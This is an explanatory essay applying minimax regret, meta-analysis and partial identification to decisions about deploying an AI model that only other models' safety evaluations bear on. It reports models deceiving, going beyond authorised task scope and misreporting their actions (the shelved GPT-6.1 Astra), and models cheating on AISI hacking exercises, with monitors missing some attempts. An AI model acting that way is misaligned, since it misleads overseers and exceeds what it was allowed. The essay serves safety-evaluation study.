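# Minimax-regret deployment decisions for a new AI model when safety evaluations exist only for other models

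## The decision and the terms it needs

Minimax regret is a criterion for choosing between actions whose results are unknown. The decision maker works out the most welfare each action could lose compared with the best choice in hindsight, then takes the action with the smallest maximum loss. The economist Charles Manski and others have applied the criterion to medicine, where doctors often have to choose a treatment using trials in other kinds of patient. A similar problem arises in artificial intelligence when someone must decide whether to deploy a new model before anyone has tested it for safety, using only safety results from other models.

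The decision is whether to deploy the new model or withhold it. The evaluated models, those with safety results, may be earlier versions from the same company or competitors' products. Withholding the new model usually leaves an older one in service, with whatever harm it does, so any gain or loss from the new model is measured relative to keeping the older one.

### Who has to decide

Developers face the choice before they finish testing. In August 2026, after internal evaluations, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities in its upcoming model Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The company expanded its safety testing and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. Astra already had some results of its own, so it was only partly untested. But for any behaviour a developer has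 not yet tested, the only evidence comes from earlier models.

Safety evaluations of other models can mislead. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond what it was asked to do. It also did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of keeping to the authorised scope of a task and one of reporting the actions taken, according to Kanchwala, in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. Anyone who had relied on the predecessor's results would have been too optimistic on both counts, and OpenAI avoided this mistake only because it had tested the new model.

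The case also shows that companies sometimes withhold models. Two months later, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up with the pace of development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

A customer who has built a product on one model faces the same decision whenever the supplier releases another. According to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra and then GPT-6 Sol and Luna in September 2026, with GPT-6.1 Astra due in October. A customer whose own safety tests take six weeks could not have kept up with these releases.

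Some sites host model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, for anyone to download. A host can take down a page but cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. In July 2025 OpenAI delayed an open-weight model to allow more safety tests. Its head of research, Aidan Clark, explained that "This one can't be deprecated," according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025).

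### What a safety evaluation yields

A safety evaluation runs a model through many tasks and counts how often it does something it should not. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), is a typical example. AISI gives models hacking exercises in which they must find a hidden string of characters under set rules. It counts an attempt as cheating when the model goes outside the scope of the task or breaks a rule, and it uses a second language model to find such attempts. All five models cheated in some runs. GPT-5.4 did so in 67 of 475 runs, or 14.1 per cent. Claude Mythos Preview had the lowest rate, 7.8 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

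Another 475 runs of GPT-5.4 would give a slightly different figure. The standard error measures how much such figures typically vary. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives it as √(p(1 − p)/n) for a rate p over n independent runs. For GPT-5.4 it is 1.6 percentage points. The 95 per cent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the measured rate, from 11.0 to 17.2 per cent.

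Independence is a strong assumption, because test questions often come in groups and a model that fails one question in a group tends to fail the others. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for the groups roughly tripled the standard error. If AISI's runs were clustered as strongly, the interval for GPT-5.4 would widen to roughly 5 to 24 per cent.

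*New Report*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes performance on the fixed set of questions in a test from performance across the wider universe of similar questions. A deployment decision depends on the rate across that wider universe. The intervals for this rate are wider because chance also affects which questions are in the test.

Some errors do not shrink as the tester makes more runs. AISI treats its cheating rates as lower bounds because the monitoring model may miss some attempts. If the monitor consistently fails to detect a certain kind of cheating, more runs will not correct the undercount.

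Miller opens with a choice between two fictional models that a company might deploy, Galleon and Dreadnought, and lists their scores in a table. If one of the models were untested, its column would be empty.

### From a rate to a net benefit

A rate of 14 per cent is neither acceptable nor unacceptable until someone says what is at stake. Let p be the new model's true rate of bad behaviour in the use that the decision maker has in mind. Suppose each task brings a gain g over the status quo, and each instance of bad behaviour costs h. The net benefit of deploying, per task, is then

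B(p) = g − h × p.

Deploying is right when B is positive, which happens when p lies below the break-even rate g/h. Take g = 4 and h = 50, in whatever units the decision maker uses for welfare. The break-even rate is 8 per cent. A model that never misbehaves has a net benefit of 4, and one that misbehaves 14 per cent of the time has a net benefit of −3. If AISI's cheating rates happened to be the rates in use, Claude Mythos Preview would just pass and GPT-5.4 would fail clearly. (They are rates on hacking exercises, so nobody should use them that way without further argument.)

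The straight line is a simplification, because harm may grow faster than the rate, and a single catastrophe can outweigh any number of useful tasks. The evaluation also doesn't provide g and h. Manski (2019), in *Econometrics for Decision Making*, calls the welfare function subjective because it expresses what the decision maker wants to achieve. A developer who counts revenue and a regulator who counts harm to the public can agree on every measured rate and still have different break-even points.

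### Sampling error and partial identification

Suppose an evaluated model misbehaved in 60 of 1,000 runs. Its estimated rate is 6 per cent and, if the runs are independent, the 95 per cent interval is 4.5 to 7.5 per cent. Suppose also that the decision maker believes the new model's true rate could differ from the evaluated model's by up to 4 percentage points. This largest credible difference is called a transport bound. Extending the interval by 4 points on each side gives a range of 0.5 to 11.5 per cent for the new model.

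| Runs of the evaluated model | Interval for its rate | Range for the new model's rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.5 to 7.5% | 0.5 to 11.5% |
| 100,000 | 5.85 to 6.15% | 1.85 to 10.15% |
| Unlimited | 6% exactly | 2 to 10% |

Going from 1,000 runs to 100,000 nearly eliminates the sampling error, the part of the uncertainty that shrinks as the tester makes more runs. The remaining 8 points of width come from partial identification, which means that even unlimited data would only confine the quantity to a range. This range matters for the choice because, with a break-even rate of 8 per cent, the net benefit of deploying could be anything from 3 down to −1. The decision maker could test the evaluated model for another year and still not know whether the net benefit of deploying the new model is positive or negative.

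Medicine has the same difficulty. US life tables put the average remaining life of a 50-year-old black man at 26.6 years, but they do not record blood pressure. In *Reasonable Patient Care Under Uncertainty*, Manski (2018) combined the tables with survey data on how common high blood pressure is, and could only place the average for such men with high blood pressure between 14.3 and 38.5 years. More death certificates would not narrow that range unless they recorded blood pressure. In his lectures, *Personalized Patient Care Under Uncertainty*, Manski (2018) argues that identification problems of this sort are often the main difficulty, and that an honest answer to a patient who asks about a risk may be a range such as "20 to 40 percent".

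A decision maker can always narrow the range by assuming more. If they assume that the new model behaves exactly like the old one, the 4 points become zero and the new model's rate is 6 per cent, well below break-even. Manski calls the drawback the Law of Decreasing Credibility: the stronger the assumptions, the less credible the conclusion. His method for medical evidence, which turns trial results from other groups into a range for the patient at hand, keeps the assumptions weak and accepts a wider range.

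### Choosing without knowing

Decision theory starts with a list of the possibilities that the decision maker takes seriously. Each possibility is called a state of nature, and the list is called the state space. Two states are enough for a first look. The new model is either safe (a rate of zero in the numbers above) or unsafe (a rate of 14 per cent). Deploying gains 4 if the model is safe and loses 3 if it is unsafe. Withholding gives 0 in both states.

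One action dominates another if it does at least as well in every state and better in some. Manski calls the rule against picking a dominated action "close to universally accepted". Neither action dominates the other in this example, so the rule does not apply here. Manski says that in such cases there is no optimal way to choose, "only various reasonable ways".

The welfare from action c in state s is w(c, s). The regret of c in state s is the welfare of the best action in that state minus w(c, s). Withholding a safe model has a regret of 4, the forgone gain, and deploying an unsafe one has a regret of 3.

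| Action | Welfare if safe | Welfare if unsafe | Worst welfare | Regret if safe | Regret if unsafe | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy | 4 | −3 | −3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Withhold | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The maximin criterion picks the action whose worst possible welfare is highest. The worst possible welfare is 0 from withholding and −3 from deploying, so a decision maker who follows maximin withholds. They would still withhold if the possible gain from deploying were 4,000 instead of 4, because only the worst outcomes matter under maximin.

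Minimax regret compares the entries in the last column instead. The largest regret is 3 for deploying and 4 for withholding, so the decision maker deploys, knowing beforehand that this will fall short of the best available choice by at most 3, whichever state is true. This comparison assumes the choice is all or nothing. Manski notes that when a planner can split a population between two options, the minimax-regret choice under uncertainty is always some mixture of them.

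The Bayesian criterion also requires a probability for each state. If q is the probability that the model is safe, deploying has an expected welfare of 4q − 3(1 − q), or 7q − 3. This is greater than 0 when q exceeds 3/7, about 43 per cent.

Abraham Wald built the general theory in papers of 1939 and 1945 and a book of 1950. Manski quotes Wald's defence of the minimax approach as reasonable when no prior probability distribution exists or the experimenter does not know it. In 1951, Leonard Savage sharply distinguished maximin from minimax regret. He called maximin "ultrapessimistic" but did not think the same of minimax regret.

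Whether to take a Bayesian approach here depends on the grounds for choosing q. A decision maker with good grounds for a q of 0.3 should withhold the model. Minimax regret does not use q, so it would ignore that knowledge and still lead them to deploy. But when the model is new and untested, the grounds for any q are likely to be weak. Manski cites the Bayesian statistician James Berger's warning that an analysis with an inappropriate prior can be "terrible in a practical sense".

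In a table with two states and an all-or-nothing choice, minimax regret always gives the same answer as a Bayesian who sets q at one half. A Bayesian can therefore object that the rule has a prior of its own. But someone who follows the rule doesn't have to believe that q is one half, because the guarantee of losing at most 3 holds for every q.

A more practical worry is that the choice can depend on which states are listed. If we add a third state in which the new model misbehaves 30 per cent of the time, deploying has a net benefit of −11 in that state. The largest regret of deploying rises from 3 to 11, and the minimax-regret choice changes to withholding. A Bayesian could give the new state a probability of 1 per cent, and it would have little effect on the calculation. Under minimax regret (and under maximin), the most extreme states determine the choice, so anyone who uses either criterion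 needs a good argument for where the range of states ends.

Unlimited test data could rule out some states, but a finite number of runs cannot, because an unlucky sample might come from any of them. Wald's answer was to judge the whole rule by which a decision maker turns data into an action, such as "deploy if the evaluated model misbehaved in fewer than 8 per cent of its runs". Manski describes scoring a rule in each state by averaging the welfare it would yield over all possible samples and comparing this average with the best welfare possible in that state. If the new model is unsafe, and one sample in five would lead the decision maker to deploy it anyway, the rule's expected regret in that state is a fifth of 3, or 0.6.

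## From an average across models to a range for the new one

A decision maker usually has evaluations of more than one model. A developer may hold results for several earlier models, and outside testers publish results for its competitors' models. The usual way to combine several studies is to average their results. Statisticians call this meta-analysis, and medical researchers routinely use it to combine clinical trials.

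Suppose three models, A, B and C, have taken the same safety test.

| Evaluated model | Runs with bad behaviour | Rate | Standard error | Weight in a simple meta-analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 of 1,000 | 6% | 0.8 points | 76% |
| B | 20 of 200 | 10% | 2.1 points | 10% |
| C | 56 of 400 | 14% | 1.7 points | 14% |

### Two averages and a prediction

In the simplest kind of meta-analysis, the analyst assumes that all three models have the same true rate and that the measured rates differ only because of sampling error. The analyst then averages the results, weighting each in proportion to one over its squared standard error. This inverse-variance average is 7.5 per cent here, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 6.2 to 8.8. A decision maker who took the average as a prediction for the new model would deploy it, because the average is below the break-even rate of 8 per cent used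 earlier.

The gap between A and C is much too large to be sampling error, so a single true rate is hard to believe. The standard remedy comes from DerSimonian and Laird's *Meta-Analysis in Clinical Trials* (1986), which splits each result yᵢ into a true effect and a sampling error, yᵢ = θᵢ + eᵢ. It then splits the true effect into a mean and a deviation from it, θᵢ = μ + δᵢ. The variance of the deviations, usually written τ², measures how much the true effects differ between studies. Statisticians call this the random-effects model because it treats the true effects as random draws around μ.

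To estimate τ², the analyst first computes Q = Σwᵢ(yᵢ − ȳ)², where wᵢ is one over the squared standard error and ȳ is the inverse-variance average. If all k studies had the same true effect, Q would come out at around k − 1. Any excess points to real differences:

τ² = max{0, [Q − (k − 1)] / [Σwᵢ − Σwᵢ²/Σwᵢ]}.

Each study then gets a new weight of one over the sum of τ² and its squared standard error. In the example, Q is 19.4, compared with about 2 expected from sampling error alone, and τ is 4.4 percentage points. That is large enough that differences in sampling error barely affect the weights, so each model gets roughly a third. The average rises to 9.8 per cent, with an interval of 4.6 to 15.1, and the decision changes to withholding.

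Real differences between studies are common. DerSimonian and Laird found evidence of them in five of the nine sets of trials they checked, which came from eight published reviews.

But both confidence intervals show how precisely the analyst knows a mean, not where the new model is likely to fall. Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter (2009), in *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis*, illustrated the difference with two sets of studies that had the same mean and the same standard error of the mean. One set contained eight real trials of albumin, a blood protein, in critically ill patients, and showed no sign that the effect varied. The other contained 80 invented studies with very different effects.

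Higgins and colleagues proposed reporting a prediction interval, which is meant to contain the true effect in a new study:

μ̂ ± t × √(τ² + SE²).

Here μ̂ is the random-effects average, SE is its standard error, and t comes from Student's t distribution with k − 2 degrees of freedom. With three models, t is 12.7 and the interval runs from 0 to 75 per cent, which is too wide to be useful. With ten models and the same mean and spread, t would fall to 2.3 and the interval would narrow to roughly 0 to 20 per cent. Even with unlimited models, the range would be about 1 to 18 per cent, because the new model could be as far from the mean as the evaluated ones are.

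The formula also has statistical weaknesses. *When should meta‐analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* describes its t distribution as an ad hoc allowance for not knowing τ². Mátrai, Kói and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis*, tested this and other versions of the formula in simulations. With few studies, most intervals covered nearly all of the true effects and some covered far fewer, so a method that averages 95 per cent coverage can still produce a single interval that covers much less. Most meta-analyses include few studies. Villner and Bottai (2025), in *A Review of Methods for Research Synthesis*, cite a count showing that 75 per cent of the random-effects analyses in the Cochrane database of medical reviews included fewer than five.

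### An average of what?

Manski (2019), in *Meta-Analysis for Medical Decisions*, makes the more basic objection that an average across studies may not be the number a doctor needs. His example is an average across 134 studies of bariatric surgery, which treats obesity, from a 2004 meta-analysis by Buchwald and colleagues. Under the random-effects model, this average estimates the mean of a hypothetical population of studies from which the 134 came. But a surgeon needs to know how the operation turns out among people like the patient being treated. There is no reason for the two to agree, because the weights in the average depend on how precise each study is and not on how closely its patients resemble the surgeon's patient.

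Villner and Bottai also interpret the random-effects average as a measure of the central tendency of existing research. A weighted average of odds ratios is even harder to interpret because, according to *A causal meta-analysis framework for clinical trials with unequal randomization ratios*, it does not correspond to any target population. The paper's remedy is to choose a target population first and set the weights to match it. That is closer to what a decision maker needs, but it still depends on the assumption that the relation between treatment and outcome carries over to that population.

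Precision weights don't account for how similar each model is to the new one. If we add to A, B and C an old, small model D that misbehaved in 1,000 of 100,000 runs, the inverse-variance average falls from 7.5 to 1.0 per cent, although D may have almost nothing in common with the new model. Random-effects weights would reduce this effect, but D would still count about as much as any of the others.

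People often defend averages by appeal to the "wisdom of crowds", the idea, popularised by James Surowiecki's 2004 book of that name, that a group's average prediction beats its members' predictions. Manski argues that this is a result of algebra. Let L be a loss function that is convex, meaning that each further point of error costs at least as much as the last. Then for any predictions yᵢ and any truth θ,

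L(ȳ − θ) ≤ (1/k) ΣL(yᵢ − θ),

where ȳ is now the plain average. The loss from the average prediction is never greater than the average loss from the individual predictions. Mathematicians know this as Jensen's inequality, and it holds whether the crowd is wise or not.

Suppose the new model's true rate is 2 per cent. The plain average of A, B and C is 10 per cent, so its squared error is 64. The three individual squared errors are 16, 64 and 144, with an average of about 75. The plain average therefore has a lower squared error than the three models have on average, but it is 8 points out, while A alone is only 4 points out. The inequality shows only that averaging is better than picking one of the three at random, and nobody who knows something about the models would pick at random.

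### The case for pooling

In *Meta-Analysis in Clinical Trials Revisited* (2015), DerSimonian and Laird had already answered a related criticism, that the studies in a meta-analysis are not a random sample from any recognisable population. They replied that this is true of most science, since researchers treat the patients and clinics in a trial as random samples when they are not. They saw the main purpose of a meta-analysis as summarising what researchers have learned and measuring how much results differ beyond sampling error.

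Measuring how much studies differ can help explain why they differ. They had earlier reanalysed 23 studies of coaching for the SAT, an American college admissions test, from which other reviewers had concluded that coaching works. Studies without a concurrent control group showed large gains, but in studies that matched or randomised students, the gains were too small to matter. The spread in results led them to this explanation, which a single average would have hidden.

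The reply works as a defence of meta-analysis as a summary of past results. It is much less useful to someone who has to treat a patient or deploy a model, because even a fair summary may predict the next result poorly.

Bayesians have a better answer, which does not depend on sampling. Higgins and colleagues base the random-effects model on exchangeability, the judgement that the true effects may differ but the analyst cannot tell beforehand which will be larger. If the new model is exchangeable with the evaluated ones, their results bear directly on it, and the prediction interval gives a range for the right quantity, the new model's true effect.

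There is also good evidence that pooling improves predictions. In *Meta-analysis with a single study*, van Zwet, Więcek and Gelman (2024) studied how to estimate the average effect across similar trials from just one of them, which is much like having only one evaluated model. They used 1,635 medical meta-analyses to estimate how large effects usually are and how much they vary. The variation between trials of the same treatment was typically about half the size of the effect. In a simulated copy of this collection, the ordinary 95 per cent interval from a single trial contained the average effect only 82 per cent of the time. When they used the collection as a prior, meaning a probability distribution fixed before looking at the trial, the interval contained the average effect 93 per cent of the time. Doing the same for AI safety would require a comparable record of how much results on one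 test vary between models.

*HiBayES*, a framework from AISI (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), applies hierarchical Bayesian models, which pool in this way, to AI evaluations whose data have several levels, such as questions within tests and tests within subject areas. One example compares Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o on four tests of coding and reasoning. Each model's overall ability is μ + σz, where μ is the mean across models, σ is the spread between them and z is a draw from a standard normal distribution. Because the models share μ and σ, a result for one affects the estimate for the other (partial pooling), and estimates move towards the mean (shrinkage). Partial pooling helps most when data are scarce, as in another example, where the cost of running reasoning models limited the team to ten attempts at each task.

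Other researchers pool results within a test. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) compared people who had an AI model with people who had only the internet, and pooled partially across five tasks. In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn and Gray pool across clusters of similar prompts in tests of resistance to attack, and report reductions of 4 to 73 per cent in mean absolute error.

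All these analysts use pooling to learn more about models that someone has tested. The same method could predict an untested model's rate by drawing a new z using the estimates of μ and σ. But two models give very little information about the spread between models, so the prediction for a third would depend mostly on the prior for σ. Luettgau and colleagues use a prior with a scale of 0.1 in log odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). If σ is 0.1 and the mean rate is 14 per cent, then 95 per cent of models should have rates between 11.8 and 16.5 per cent. Yet on AISI's own cheating test, Claude Mythos Preview's rate was little more than half of GPT-5.4's. A prior that does little harm when there are thousands of results from the model in question can therefore act as a very tight transport bound when there are none.

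### When models can count as draws from one population

Sometimes they really are draws, for example when a developer trains the same model twenty times from different random starting points, tests nineteen of the copies and deploys the twentieth. No one could predict which copy would behave worst, so the nineteen results are good evidence about the twentieth. Because the net benefit is linear in the rate, a decision maker who wants the highest expected welfare needs only the mean rate. At a mean rate of 9.8 per cent, the expected net benefit is 4 − 50 × 0.098, or −0.9, however widely the rates vary.

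The average also matters to a regulator writing a rule for a whole class of models. The total effect of allowing them all depends on their average net benefit, weighted by how much people use each one. Manski's objection is much weaker here because the decision is about the whole population of models.

The decision maker usually knows things that set a particular new model apart from the evaluated ones. It may be more capable, come from another company or have had a different kind of safety training. Higgins and colleagues accept that exchangeability is inappropriate when the analyst believes that such characteristics matter. The analyst can instead use meta-regression, which fits a line relating the results to a characteristic such as capability and treats only the deviations from that line as exchangeable. This requires a fair number of evaluated models. It also requires extending the line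 beyond the data whenever the new model is the most capable yet, which is often why the decision is difficult.

Bayesian averaging gives each study a probability of being the one that estimates the right quantity. Manski objects that the right quantity may differ from what any of the studies estimated. This criticism is fair, and it applies equally to giving the new model a 60 per cent chance of behaving exactly like A and a 40 per cent chance of behaving exactly like B. Hierarchical models avoid it because they allow the new model to differ from both.

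### A range from each result

Manski's alternative begins with the prediction the decision maker needs. A doctor needs E(y|x₀), the mean outcome y among patients with the attributes x₀ that the doctor can observe. Someone deciding whether to deploy a new model needs p, the model's true rate of bad behaviour in its intended use.

Next, the decision maker takes each study separately and works out which values of that quantity are credible, given the study's result and the assumptions they are willing to defend. These values normally form a range. The range narrows to a single value if the study settles the question, and it includes every logically possible value (0 to 100 per cent for a rate) if the study is irrelevant.

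Finally, the decision maker keeps only the values that lie in every range. This intersection runs from the highest of the lower ends to the lowest of the upper ends.

Suppose for now that the rates of A, B and C are exact. The decision maker thinks the new model's rate could differ from A's by up to 4 points, from B's by up to 3 and from C's by up to 5. (Each of these transport bounds needs its own justification.) The new model's rate would then be 2 to 10 per cent based on A, 7 to 13 based on B and 9 to 19 based on C. The three ranges overlap between 9 and 10 per cent, where the net benefit of deploying is between −0.5 and −1, so withholding is right at every point in the overlap. The inverse-variance average of 7.5 per cent, which favoured deployment, lies outside the overlap, so it must be wrong if the rates and transport bounds are correct.

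If the decision maker thinks that the old model D has no bearing on the new model, D's range is 0 to 100 per cent, which leaves the intersection unchanged even when D's result comes from 100,000 runs.

One bad range can spoil an intersection, a weakness that averages lack. If the new model could differ from C by 7 points, C's range should start at 7 per cent. The intersection then becomes 7 to 10 per cent, and deploying might be right after all. It therefore makes sense to repeat the calculation with each model left out. The range is 7 to 10 per cent without C, 9 to 10 without B and 9 to 13 without A, so the firm verdict against deployment depends on C. A very narrow intersection of wide ranges deserves suspicion because it may come from evidence that nearly conflicts.

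Manski set out the same approach in the journal *Epidemiology* in 2020 under the name patient-centred meta-analysis. Few people have adopted it so far. Villner and Bottai's table of methods lists several papers for every other approach but only Manski's for this one. In related work, *Precision medicine in cardiorenal and metabolic diseases with routinely collected clinical data* repeats the complaint that a pooled effect may have no clear meaning for a patient, and describes applying partial identification to a large trial of the diabetes drug empagliflozin.

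### Blood pressure with and without drugs

Manski's example is about Americans aged 60 or over who have been diagnosed with high blood pressure. He aims to predict what their average systolic pressure (the higher of the two numbers in a reading) would be if they all took drugs for it, and what it would be if none of them did.

Three randomised trials bear on this. Beckett and colleagues enrolled people aged 80 or over in Europe, China, Australasia and Tunisia. The SHEP trial enrolled Americans aged 60 or over, and Staessen and colleagues enrolled Europeans of the same ages. All three excluded people with various other illnesses and admitted only those whose blood pressure was at least 160 mm Hg (millimetres of mercury) after some months without treatment. After two years, average pressure was 145 in the treated group and 160 in the placebo group in Beckett and colleagues' trial, 142 and 154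 in SHEP, and 151 and 161 in Staessen and colleagues' trial.

The other source is NHANES, a national health survey that measured the blood pressure of 4,837 people in the group of interest between 2007 and 2016. The 94 per cent who took drugs averaged 135.3, and the 6 per cent who did not averaged 142.2. These people were in ordinary care, but they were not randomly assigned to treatment, so those who took drugs may differ in other ways from those who did not.

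Manski handles this by assuming nothing about who gets treated. The average if everyone took drugs has two parts:

average = 0.94 × 135.3 + 0.06 × (unknown average for the untreated, had they taken drugs).

For the unknown part, Manski uses limits of 100.7 and 182.0, which cut off the lowest and highest 2.5 per cent of readings in the survey. The average if everyone took drugs must then lie between about 133 and 138. If no one took them, the unknown part would make up 94 per cent of the total, so the survey barely narrows the range for the average, which is 103 to 180.

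Manski supposes that each average from the trials could differ by up to 15 mm Hg from the figure for older Americans in ordinary care.

| Group | Beckett | SHEP | Staessen | NHANES | Intersection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 145 to 175 | 139 to 169 | 146 to 176 | 103 to 180 | 146 to 169 |
| Treated | 130 to 160 | 127 to 157 | 136 to 166 | 133 to 138 | 136 to 138 |

With treatment, average blood pressure is in the range [136, 138], with the lower end from Staessen and the upper end from the survey. Without treatment, the range is [146, 169], from Staessen and SHEP. Treating everyone would therefore lower average pressure by between 8 and 33 mm Hg. The plain average of the three treated groups is 146, well above the range with treatment, so under these assumptions it cannot be the right prediction for older Americans.

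The 15 is only an illustration. Manski says that a panel of experts may find it hard to defend any particular figure, but he insists that they try. He thinks it "cannot suffice" to mention only in words that a trial may not apply elsewhere, as medical researchers generally do.

### Gaps between a test and a deployment

A medical study's findings can differ from what a doctor needs to know because the study measured a different outcome, included different people or used a different treatment. Each of these differences has a counterpart in AI evaluations.

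| Gap | In medicine | In AI evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Researchers measure a stand-in, such as blood pressure, for what matters to the patient | Testers count runs that a monitoring model flags, and the decision maker cares about harm |
| Subjects | The trial excluded patients like this one | The testers ran other models |
| Treatment | Patients in trials often don't know which drug they are taking, and get more attention than usual | Testers choose prompts, tools and limits that differ from those in use |

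The transport bound covers only the gap in subjects. The monitor's mistakes and the different set-up need their own allowances, and in the worst case all three add up. Suppose the measured rate is 6 per cent and the transport bound is 4 points. If the monitor's mistakes could shift the rate by 3 points and the different set-up by another 2, the range for the new model is 0 to 15 per cent. Testing the new model on the same evaluation would remove the 4 points and leave the other 5.

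The set-up may well deserve more than 2 points. Luettgau and colleagues point out that performance on agent tasks, in which a model takes many steps and uses tools, often varies dramatically with reasoning effort and the software around the model.

When models take the same test, their results all have the same gaps in outcome and treatment. For example, adding a sixth model to AISI's five would not reveal a kind of cheating that the monitor misses in all of them. By contrast, the blood-pressure ranges narrowed so much because the trials and the survey had different weaknesses.

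An AI developer could look for a similar contrast by auditing evaluated models that are already in use. Suppose that reviewers can check 94 per cent of a model's tasks and find bad behaviour in 5 per cent of those. In the tasks they can't check, the rate could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent. By Manski's arithmetic, the model's overall rate lies between 4.7 and 10.7 per cent. The developer doesn't have to adjust this range for an artificial set-up, but still needs a transport bound to apply it to the new model.

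### When the ranges do not overlap

If the decision maker had given C a transport bound of 3 points instead of 5, C's range would have been 11 to 17 per cent. A's range stops at 10 per cent, so the two ranges would not have overlapped. Manski concludes that in such a case some of the findings or some of the assumptions must be wrong. *Partial Identification of the Average Causal Effect in Multiple Study Populations* makes the same point for epidemiology, where an empty intersection is evidence that at least one assumption fails in at least one study. An empty intersection does not show the decision maker which finding or assumption is wrong.

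Transport bounds can be checked against each other. If the new model's rate is within 4 points of A's and within 3 points of C's, then A's and C's rates can differ by at most 7 points. They differ by 8, so at least one of the bounds is too small. In general, the transport bounds of any two evaluated models must add up to at least the difference between their true rates.

The blood-pressure figures narrowly pass a similar check. The treated patients in Staessen's trial averaged 151 mm Hg, while the average for older Americans is at most 138, according to the survey. Any bound on the trials below about 13 mm Hg would leave the intersection empty, so the data rule out a bound of 10 but allow Manski's 15.

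Passing the check doesn't prove that a bound is large enough. Even if A, B and C have nearly identical rates, the new model could be far from all of them. If the ranges have no value in common, widening every bound until the ranges just overlap is a poor fix, because it turns a contradiction into a single prediction that looks exact. It would be better to find out why the models differ so much, or to drop the assumption with the weakest support and accept whatever range remains.

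### Noise makes the range too narrow

Test results contain sampling error, so intersecting the ranges calculated from them as if they were exact gives a range that is too narrow on average. The upper end of the intersection is the lowest of several upper ends, so it tends to come from a model whose measured rate was too low by chance. Similarly, the lower end tends to come from a model whose measured rate was too high.

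Suppose every evaluated model has a true rate of 6 per cent and a transport bound of 4 points. The correct range is then 2 to 10 per cent, 8 points wide, however many models are evaluated. But with 200 runs per model, each measured rate has a standard error of 1.7 points, and the estimated range shrinks as models are added.

| Evaluated models | Average width of the estimated range |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 points |
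| 2 | 6.1 points |
| 5 | 4.1 points |
| 10 | 2.8 points |

The decision maker has learned nothing new about the limits of the range from the extra models, and the added precision is false. With a hundred such models, the intersection would be empty more than half the time even though every assumption was true. An empty intersection of noisy results may therefore be due to chance.

A simple correction is to widen each range for sampling error before intersecting them. With k models, the decision maker can use confidence intervals at a level of 1 − 0.05/k, which is 99.5 per cent for ten models. The chance that any of the ten intervals excludes its model's true rate is then at most 5 per cent. If the transport bounds are right, the intersection contains the new model's rate at least 95 per cent of the time. In the example, this adds about 4.7 points to each side of every range, and the intersection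 typically runs from 0 to 12 per cent. That is wider than the correct range of 2 to 10 per cent, but safer than a range that is too narrow.

Manski avoids most of the problem in the blood-pressure example by pooling ten years of the survey, because each two-year round included only 54 to 71 untreated people. For other cases, Manski cites a simple heuristic by Kreider and Pepper (2007) and a formal theory by Chernozhukov, Lee and Rosen (2013). These methods produce confidence sets, which limit how often the range misses the truth but don't account for how much welfare would be lost through a wrong decision. Manski would prefer to apply Wald's approach and judge the whole procedure by the decisions it leads to, but in 2019 called applying it to this kind of meta-analysis "presently an open subject".

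## Assumptions that carry a result from one model to another

A transport assumption is a claim about how the new model's true rate relates to the evaluated models' true rates. The transport bounds used so far are one kind, and other kinds are stronger or weaker.

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, explain why researchers often warn that results may not carry over but don't state an assumption under which they would. Researchers seem prudent when they list "threats" but attract criticism when they make an assumption explicit, so they "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". A developer does the same when it publishes a page of caveats and then launches a model because its predecessor did well.

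Below, p is the new model's true rate of bad behaviour and pₖ is the true rate of evaluated model k. The rates of models A, B and C are again 6, 10 and 14 per cent, treated as exact, and the break-even rate is 8 per cent.

### Equal rates

The strongest assumption is p = pₖ, meaning that the new model's rate equals that of evaluated model k. It can't hold for A, B and C together because their rates differ, so the decision maker must pick one, and that choice determines whether to deploy. Deploying has a net benefit of 1 per task if the new model's rate equals A's, and −3 if it equals C's.

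The equality assumption is reasonable when the new model is an old one renamed, with its weights unchanged. It is much less reasonable for a successor trained further, and it would have been false for GPT-6.1 Astra.

Doctors make the same assumption when they apply a pooled result to a group that the trials barely included. Dahabreh, Petito and colleagues (2019), in *Towards causally interpretable meta-analysis*, give the example of ACE inhibitors, a type of blood-pressure drug, in people with kidney disease. A meta-analysis of 11 trials found that the drugs slowed the disease, with the most benefit in patients who had a lot of protein in their urine. Only 6 per cent of the participants were African American, and seven of the trials had none. Among African Americans the disease more often results from high blood pressure, which generally responds better to other drugs, so the pooled estimate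 would be of limited use for them.

### Equal rates after adjustment

A weaker assumption allows for differences that someone has measured. In Pearl and Bareinboim's example, a trial in Los Angeles has estimated a treatment's effect at each age, and New Yorkers are older on average. If the effect at any given age is the same in both cities, then

effect in New York = Σ (effect in Los Angeles at age z) × (share of New Yorkers aged z),

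where the sum runs over all ages. Pearl and Bareinboim call this a transport formula.

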